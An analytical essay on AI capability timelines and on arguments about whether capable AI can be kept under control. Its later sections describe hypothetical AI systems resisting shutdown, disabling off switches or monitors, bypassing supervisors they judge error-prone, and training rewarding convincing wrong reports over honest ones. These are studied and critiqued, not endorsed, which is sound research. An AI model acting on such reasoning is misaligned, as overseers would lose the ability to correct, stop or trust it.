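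Errors in the human times may affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift a forecast date by about five months if the doubling time is four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

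How much AI can do in ordinary work is a bigger uncertainty. From the companies' internal data, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Even after a generous correction for unclear instructions and faulty tools, the OpenAI figure is only a thirty-third of what test scores imply. An agent that starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 needs 9.3 more doublings to reach a work-month. If each doubling takes four months, it would get there in late 2029 instead of 2028, and if each takes seven months, in early 2032 instead of 2029.

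Naam thinks even those rates are too fast for work of this kind. OpenAI's figures partly conflict with his view, though at a lower success rate. According to the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

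Both findings could be right if agents' ability to finish long jobs some of the time is improving faster than their reliability on short ones. There is some sign of this in METR's data too. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from about 4.9 hours to 12, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. The confidence intervals overlap, so comparing these two models doesn't settle the question. If the pattern is real, forecasts based on 50% success will be increasingly misleading about when AI can work unsupervised.

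### Whether the trend can last

Part of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share of the computing budget. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the budget, a company can increase it fiftyfold by moving money from elsewhere. A second fiftyfold increase would bring spending on reinforcement learning alone to about 25 times the whole original budget. The philosopher Toby Ord has similarly argued that the fast gains of the past two years depend on increases in computing that companies can't keep repeating.

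METR looked for such limits during its study of Anthropic and saw no evidence of an important one in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR changed its mind about possible limits several times during the project and had little confidence in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it does not extend to 2028, and most of the dates in the work-month table fall near or after the end of that 12-month period.

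### From automated coders to superintelligence

AI can speed up the research that produces it, which a trend line doesn't account for. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which this speedup is dramatic, and the AI Futures Model calculates the effect. The model starts with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's programmers. Once programming is automated, research depends more on the computing power available for experiments and on *research taste*, or skill at choosing which experiments to run. An AI that also has this skill becomes a *superhuman AI researcher*, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human research team without AI. It then helps to build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task, and eventually superintelligence.

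Each step can take much longer than the previous one suggests. Suppose programming takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it 20 times as fast. The research then takes 52.5% as long, so it is only 1.9 times as fast, because the team still spends as much time as before deciding what to try and waiting for results.

*AI 2027* places all the steps from full automation of coding to superintelligence in 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said this timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, though each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

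In 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a long critique of the calculations behind it. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting point. Ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35. If the forecast needs ten doublings, a starting horizon a thousand times shorter would add about ten more, but delay the result by only nine months. titotal argued that neither the historical data nor any good theory justified such a curve.

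Lifland and his colleagues replied that the curve has to bend upwards eventually, because an AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. That is a fair reason to expect some bend, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

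By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had concluded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would have or how sharply the trend should bend. It now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

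The method is easier to interpret, but its inputs are rough. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move Kokotajlo's date a year later. The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 is a median from especially heavy users and the 4 is a different kind of average from a separate survey, so some of the rise may come from comparing different groups.

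Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. The group admits it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what it already believed. One author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### The changing dates and the grades

Readers can easily mistake a change of milestone for a change of mind, since the group has published dates for several:

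| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The spring dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for Kokotajlo and from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) for Lifland. The superhuman AI researcher is the harder milestone, so the November change was bigger than it looks in the table. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

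Meanwhile, the group compared *AI 2027* with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) converted each numerical prediction into a pace of progress relative to the scenario. For example, if the scenario predicted a result in 13 months and it took 20, the pace was 65%. Their overall estimate in February 2026 was also 65%. At that pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They raised the estimate to about 75% by July and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August.

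The rising grades are weak evidence that AI progress was speeding up. Before the August grading, the group dropped its predictions for mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, and began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and unreleased models. The grades also depend on the averaging method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84%.

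### Whether AI research feeds on itself

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, though in August it had been one of the measures furthest behind. The change came almost entirely from METR's report on Anthropic.

METR used Anthropic's internal index, which combines scores from many tests. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast, according to the Chinese report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on Epoch's similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If that holds for Anthropic's index too, the horizon would double every four months at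 15 points a year and every two months at 29. At the faster rate, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would reach a work-month in a year.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues use. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But it thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began, and Anthropic's staff told it that AI mostly assisted them and did little research fully on its own. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

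Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions include METR's evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, which is that computing power grew faster.

Lifland and colleagues put METR's estimate into several calculations of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

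| Calculation | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

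These five are far from independent, because most rely on figures from Anthropic and several on the same METR estimate. The last also treats that estimate as certain. When the group also required the model to match a lower speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. A reader might have accepted that 4% and thought METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. That reader should put the chance at 25% after the report. The group instead decided that its model was wrong, though it could not say confidently where. That may be right, but a forecaster who abandons a model after one surprising result should also be less sure of the next model.

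Even a real speed-up of 1.7 doesn't prove that progress will keep accelerating. Better AI makes research faster, but further improvements also become harder to find. If the next doubling of AI's abilities takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time because AI's help outweighs the added difficulty, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within five years. If the added difficulty is greater and each doubling takes 20% longer, fewer than four would. Nobody has measured well which effect is stronger. Limited computing power could make a slowdown more likely, because even a thousand excellent AI researchers would have to wait for the machines that run their experiments.

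In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published a paper that takes seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to I. J. Good. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, by some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A simple calculation gives a similar date. Three months of work is about 500 hours, and if time horizons double every four months from Mythos Preview's level, they would reach that length in late 2027 at 50% success and in summer 2028 at 80%. The paper carries some weight because critics of the AI companies and people who run research inside them agreed on it. But real projects are messier than METR's tasks, and on Naam's figures the date would be years later.

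Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and it has promised stronger security and monitoring by then. In August it said it had not reached that point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Mowshowitz writes that Cotra, after reading METR's report, thought it had. If the feedback is strong, Anthropic's index should rise by clearly more than 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027 without a matching jump in spending. A rise of about 29 points would fit a one-time gain from better tools.

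## Theoretical arguments on whether a capable machine can be kept under control

When the first superhuman AI researcher will arrive and whether its owners could correct it or switch it off are separate questions. Nobody has had such a machine to experiment on, so for most of the past 75 years people have argued from principles about what a machine with a goal would have reason to do, and what its designers could do about it. Some of these arguments have since been proved as theorems, but under assumptions that real AI systems may not meet.

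### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing raised the problem in a BBC talk on 15 May 1951, recorded in *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture* (1951). He said that if machines came to think better than people, people might still keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not discuss whether such a machine might stop people from turning it off. In another radio talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he expected machines to take control at some stage, a danger Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon*.

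The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off might not be enough to control it, because its owner also has to know when to do so. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people could perhaps understand any machine they built, given time, but worried that they would understand it too late. Draughts programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener compared an owner who doesn't know when to stop a machine to a patient with healthy muscles who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner is able to stop production, but may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have done so six months earlier.

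Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. The danger he described arises only when the machine has the wrong purpose and people can't correct it in time. A payroll program that misapplies the overtime rules does little harm if a bookkeeper checks the payments before they go out.

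In the paper with his 1965 prediction, I. J. Good (1966) wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This is his best-known sentence, but people often quote it without the condition. The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because people would need a docile machine before they had its advice on how to keep it docile. Good nevertheless claimed in the same paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

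### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that, unlike Wiener's bottle factory, a more capable machine would try to stay on. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot built only to play chess. If somebody unplugs it, it plays no more chess, so letting that happen scores very badly by the robot's own measure. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it also has reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now. It has these reasons even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. The claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means is called *instrumental convergence*.

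The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combined it with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Together with a claim about human reaction, these ideas make an argument with six premises:

1. The system chooses its actions for their predicted effects on a goal, in many situations and over long periods.
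2. That goal could be almost anything, because intelligence does not by itself produce good goals.
3. For most goals, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and gains resources.
4. The system can work this out and has some means of acting on it.
5. Nothing in its goal or design outweighs these reasons.
6. People cannot stop it in time.

If all six are true, people lose control. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, has put probabilities on the steps of a similar argument.

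Many sceptics accept the second premise. When Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps he denied, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016). But orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not show how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. Nor does it show which goals developers will produce.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says the third premise is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to his friends. It still needs some qualification. Bostrom points out that software which can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some copy keeps the goal. An agent may also change its goal on purpose, for example to convince a trading partner that it will honour a deal. Other reasons can also outweigh a system's reason to stay on.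 If resisting shutdown has a 5% chance of ruining the task and the chance of a shutdown is only 1%, resisting makes the system less likely to complete its task.

The argument depends most on its first premise, that the system persistently pursues goals, because the other premises describe what follows if it does. A program that calculates overtime and then stops has no goal that running next month would serve. Even for an agent told to "pay the staff correctly by Friday", running after Friday would serve no purpose unless its goal also included later paydays.

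Omohundro gives a reason to expect the first premise to become true of any advanced system. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting petrol. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some measure of success, called a utility function. He therefore argues that a system that can rewrite itself would remove its inconsistent preferences, whatever its original design.

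Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, identified a gap in this reasoning in 2018. The theorem allows a utility function over anything, including the system's own behaviour. A program that always prints "hello" maximises a utility function that gives its highest score for printing "hello". It cannot be exploited by that standard, but it has no plans for the world. Consistency alone therefore does not produce a machine that seeks power. The machine would also need goals about future states of the world, which developers may well give it because customers will pay for agents that get results.

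### The off-switch game

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they are present "unless explicitly counteracted". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out one way to counteract them in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot's only aim is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know how much the action it is considering is worth to that human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or press the switch.

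Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who always judges rightly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If she judges wrongly with probability e, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth:

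0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, so if she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot serves her better by ignoring her.

The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
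| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

A robot should defer to a human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to defer, because deferring is as good as acting if the human never errs and worse if the human sometimes does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the human always judges rightly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad. They also studied a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

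Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery is fairly sure what it should do and has a passenger with poor judgement, so Δ is negative and the car shouldn't offer the toddler a switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, which it calls typically unrealistic, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

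These results apply to a robot that already aims at the human's good and treats her decision whether to switch it off as evidence about what is good for her. If the robot instead treats a shutdown as a random event and expects to be allowed to continue with probability q, then deferring to her is worth only 2q in the first example, which is never more than the value of acting at once. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips also gains nothing from deferring, since a human's opinion of what is good for her is not evidence about paperclips. The theorem therefore shows why one kind of machine would accept correction, but leaves open how to build it.

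A robot's incentive to defer to humans can also disappear. As it learns from each correction, it becomes more confident and the incentive shrinks, until it has learned all it can from the human and no longer has reason to listen. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It is harmless if what the robot has learned is true. But if its designers gave it a faulty way of learning what people value, it will be confident and wrong when it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the human is the only source of information in their game. With other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

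Designers also can't make the robot very unsure of everything, because a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Humans also often know less than the robot, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds this to the model. A bookkeeper with excellent judgement who can't see the timesheets may still reject half of the correct payments, which gives the robot the same reason to bypass her as it would have if she were careless.

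### How common power-seeking is among possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of the third premise, that most goals give a machine reason to stay switched on and gain resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) concerns simplified worlds with a finite number of states, in which an agent moves between states and receives rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

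Suppose a robot can switch off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others, and each of the four outcomes has a random reward drawn from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, it is optimal in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could expect from it across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with three outcomes open has a power of 3/4, and a state with one has a power of 1/2.

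They proved that the same tendency holds for most reward functions whenever one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other does, plus more. This tendency does not follow simply from how power is defined. An appendix describes a world in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the move to the state with less power is more likely to be optimal, because gaining power can be a detour.

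Few real systems act optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many that don't. The extended result requires only that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the system from one outcome to another. It would cover, for example, an imprecise planner that usually picks a fairly good outcome.

Both theorems count possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Even if only one goal in a thousand makes a machine accept being switched off, a developer can try to build a machine with that goal. The theorems also don't establish whether training gives a system the goal that its reward function describes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states this condition explicitly, predicting that trained systems will tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward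 they were trained on. Turner argued the same year that trained systems often won't optimise that reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, and those processes need not include any wish for reward.

### Why no program can detect every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the most sweeping formal claim in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which appeared in a journal in 2021. Their argument builds on Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish.

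Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, a procedure that always decides correctly whether a given program will hurt people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T inside a harmless simulation and then hurts people if T finishes. The new program hurts people exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

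This result does not show that any particular system is uncontrollable, because being right about every possible program is much harder than being right about one. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file, yet plenty of programs obviously won't. Engineers have gone much further with some software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, by proving mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. The impossibility proof also has little to do with intelligence, since an ordinary laptop can run the programs that defeat the checker.

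A checker can also be useful if it sometimes answers "don't know". A company that runs only programs the checker has proved safe will reject many harmless programs but run no harmful ones. Control also does not always depend on prediction. For example, a bakery can cap the payments its payroll agent makes, and the bank will enforce the cap even if nobody can foresee what the agent will try. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence that contains every program a general-purpose computer can run on data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that *strict* containment of it would require an infeasible simulation, which does not rule out looser methods.

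Proving that today's AI will do no harm is difficult for practical reasons that don't depend on Turing's theorem. Nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough for a mathematical proof, and nobody yet understands the billions of numbers in a large neural network well enough to prove much about what it will do. Wiener's worry that people might understand a machine too late describes this difficulty better than undecidability does.

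### Designing objectives and guardrails in

Yann LeCun disputes the fifth premise, that nothing in the machine's design will outweigh its reasons to resist. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that machines, unlike animals, did not evolve a survival instinct, so they won't wish to dominate anyone unless people build in that wish. This is a good reply to the fear of vengeful robots, but it doesn't address Omohundro's example of a chess robot that protects itself only because it has to keep running to play chess.

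LeCun makes a stronger argument in a 2022 position paper, which proposes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those with the lowest total penalty. Engineers would fix part of that penalty in advance. Guardrails would be additional penalties, such as a large one for any plan that brings a kitchen robot's knife near a person. The machine couldn't choose to ignore them, because it selects every action by minimising the total. A language model that has learned to refuse bad requests offers no comparable guarantee.

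Under the proposal, the machine still pursues goals, so its safety depends on engineers writing the guardrails correctly and on the machine predicting accurately when it would violate them. Engineers can easily write down "don't move a knife near a person", but they would probably have to train a network to recognise when a plan would mislead the owner. Suppose that network misses one bad plan in a thousand. If the machine considers a million bad plans, about a thousand will get past the guardrail, and the machine will choose the highest-scoring of these if it also outscores the good plans. A small error rate in the guardrail therefore doesn't guarantee a small error rate in the machine's behaviour.

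The discussion under *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a LessWrong post, includes a simpler suggestion, that separate checking code could step in whenever a plan seems to conflict with what the programmers now say they intended. This is sensible engineering and would catch gross mistakes. But it depends on describing a complicated plan to the programmers in terms they can judge, before the machine carries it out.

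Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) rejects outright the idea that a chess robot would resist being unplugged. A chess program searches only through chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside them, so no amount of computing power would lead it to protect its power supply. This is right about chess programs, and it shows that intelligence in a narrow domain isn't enough to make a machine resist shutdown. The objection doesn't apply so well to a software agent that can run any command on a company's computers, because one of those commands may stop the program that monitors it.

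### Training as a form of control

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more power over a neural network than anyone has over a person or an animal. Parents can only reward what a child visibly does, while developers can read every number in the network, and training adjusts all of them in whatever direction improves the result. Developers can also run a copy in thousands of invented situations and undo changes that go wrong. Belrose and Pope think a secret plan against humans would tend to disappear in training, because it would take up capacity without improving performance.

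They later criticised arguments that count possible goals, as Turner's theorems do. Of all the networks that fit a set of training examples perfectly, far more would fail on new examples than succeed. Someone who only counted them would expect trained networks to be useless outside their training data, but they often work well there. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the bad ones is little help in predicting which one it will find.

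This is a serious objection to any argument that moves from what is true of most possible goals to what is probably true of a particular system, but it does not show that training will find the right goal. Training changes a network according to a score, so two networks that behave identically during training get the same score, even if one of them would behave differently once nobody is checking. Training would tend to remove a hidden goal only if the goal made the network perform worse, and that effect might be very small. Scores can also be wrong. If the bakery's owner rewards an agent for payrolls that *look* correct, training will favour a convincing wrong payroll over an honest admission that a timesheet is missing. Access to every number in the network is also of limited use while people can't interpret most of them.

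Other critics doubt that trained networks have stable goals. A language model first learns to continue text written by many people, and it will write as a pacifist or a general depending on the request. Its apparent aims may change with the conversation, which would make the first premise false. Proponents of the argument reply that developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, and an agent that drops its aim at the first obstacle fails such tasks. This training should make systems more persistent, but persistence within one task is much less than a goal that lasts across every task. The argument for loss of control requires something closer to such a lasting goal, or else one very long task.

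### Limited services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could build very capable AI as many separate services, each with a narrow task and limited time and resources, instead of as a single agent with broad goals. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third check those circuits for faults. Such services could even do the research that improves AI. Each would finish its task and stop, so it would gain little from continuing to run or acquiring power.

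In the bakery, one program could read the timesheets, a second could calculate pay, and a third could compare the result with last month's before the owner approves the payments. A fault in one program would have to get past the others. Careful organisations already handle money in much the same way. The example shows that a system can be highly capable without meeting premise 1, that it pursues a goal over long periods.

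Drexler's approach is slower and less convenient than using a fully autonomous agent, because the work waits each time a person has to approve a step. A competitor may prefer an agent that does the whole job. If the bakery's owner removes her approval and lets one program direct the others, she has assembled an agent out of services. The approach is therefore partly a way of doing without fully autonomous AI, and its success depends on whether people choose to accept the limits. Companies now sell agents for long projects, which suggests that many customers won't, at least for software.

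### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, a stronger claim than any of the theorems. He gives many reasons, including that people can't fully predict a mind more capable than theirs, fully understand its explanations or verify all its code. He has also pointed out that no machine can obey every possible order, because it can't obey the order "Disobey!"

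The argument that a capable machine can't be controlled is weakest where it infers a lack of *adequate* control from a lack of *perfect* control. A machine can't obey the order "Disobey!", but neither can a bookkeeper, and that doesn't make her a danger to her employer. Passengers on a moving train can't predict a chess champion's moves, but they can predict that he won't get off to make one. General limits on prediction still leave many particular predictions possible, including whether a system will respect a certain boundary.

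Yampolskiy replies that if one failure could be fatal and a superintelligence runs forever, even a tiny failure rate eventually leads to disaster. A 0.1% risk each year adds up to almost 10% over a century and approaches certainty after several thousand years. But the argument assumes that the yearly risk stays above some fixed level. If people learned from experience and halved the risk each year, the total would never exceed 0.2%. His conclusion therefore depends on a claim about how fast safety can improve, which no impossibility theorem establishes.

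Replying to Bostrom in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. Controlling a superintelligence can belong to the first group only if there is some reason to expect a solution. Steady progress in controlling weaker systems would be one such reason, provided the methods don't depend on people being able to check the system's work.

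### Which premises observation could test

No experiment can refute the theorem about harm checkers, or Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals can combine in almost any way, since both concern what is possible. Other premises make predictions about machines that already exist:

| Premise | A possible test | What would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained systems pursue lasting goals | Give one system many unrelated tasks, with an opportunity in each to advance the same outside aim | Its apparent aims change with the wording of the task |
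| Systems act on the reasons to stay on | Let an agent discover that a shutdown will interrupt its work | It interferes no more often than when the shutdown comes after the work is finished |
| Nothing in the design outweighs those reasons | Train the agent to allow shutdown, then try unfamiliar situations | It still allows shutdown in nearly all of them |
| A more confident machine defers less | Vary how much evidence the agent has and how often its supervisor is wrong | It defers equally often in every case |
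| People cannot react in time | Plant a fault and time how long staff take to notice and stop it | They stop it before it does serious harm |

An agent of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe should defer less to its supervisor as the supervisor's record gets worse. An agent that has simply learned to obey might defer regardless, which is safer when the agent is wrong but means it could also follow a bad order. Testing how an agent responds to supervisors with better and worse records could distinguish the two.

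A single run in which an agent disables a switch would show only that such behaviour can occur. Researchers would also need to know whether the agent understood that it was disobeying, how often it disobeyed and whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it. An agent that always allows shutdown may have no reason to resist, or may never have met a situation where resisting would work. Testers could give it fake chances to resist, but a capable enough agent might recognise them as tests. The last premise, about human reaction, is easier to test on weak systems than on strong ones, because nobody can safely test whether people could stop a machine that might win.

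## Arguments about gradual loss of control through delegation

People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. Whether this could happen to a whole society depends more on why companies and governments serve people, and on how fast they hand over decisions to AI, than on the goals of AI systems.

### Older worries about technology

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that people often adjust their aims to suit the tools they have, which he called reverse adaptation. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes an example. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that handled the fruit roughly, so plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes that tasted worse. Only large farms could justify the machine's price of over $50,000, and the number of California growers fell from about 4,000 in the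 early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Any farmer could switch the machine off, but a small grower who kept picking by hand was unlikely to match its costs.

David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. Some doctors objected at once, but strong evidence that even small amounts harmed children came decades later, after engineers had designed engines and refineries around leaded fuel. Removing the lead was slow and expensive, but countries did it. The United States took from the 1970s until 1996 to remove it from road fuel, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars,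 stopped in 2021.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because none of these systems can run without people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out.

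AI that could replace people in all these roles would weaken that protection. The closest existing comparison is with *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their income from oil or similar sources. They need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say. Norway is an exception that stayed democratic after it found oil, but it was already a well-established democracy and still taxes its citizens heavily, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nothing from its people.

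Companies and governments that see the danger may still delegate to AI, because competitors that delegate more will be faster and cheaper. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people who lose their wages can still buy what they need, but they will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This moves the problem from the economy to politics, where companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

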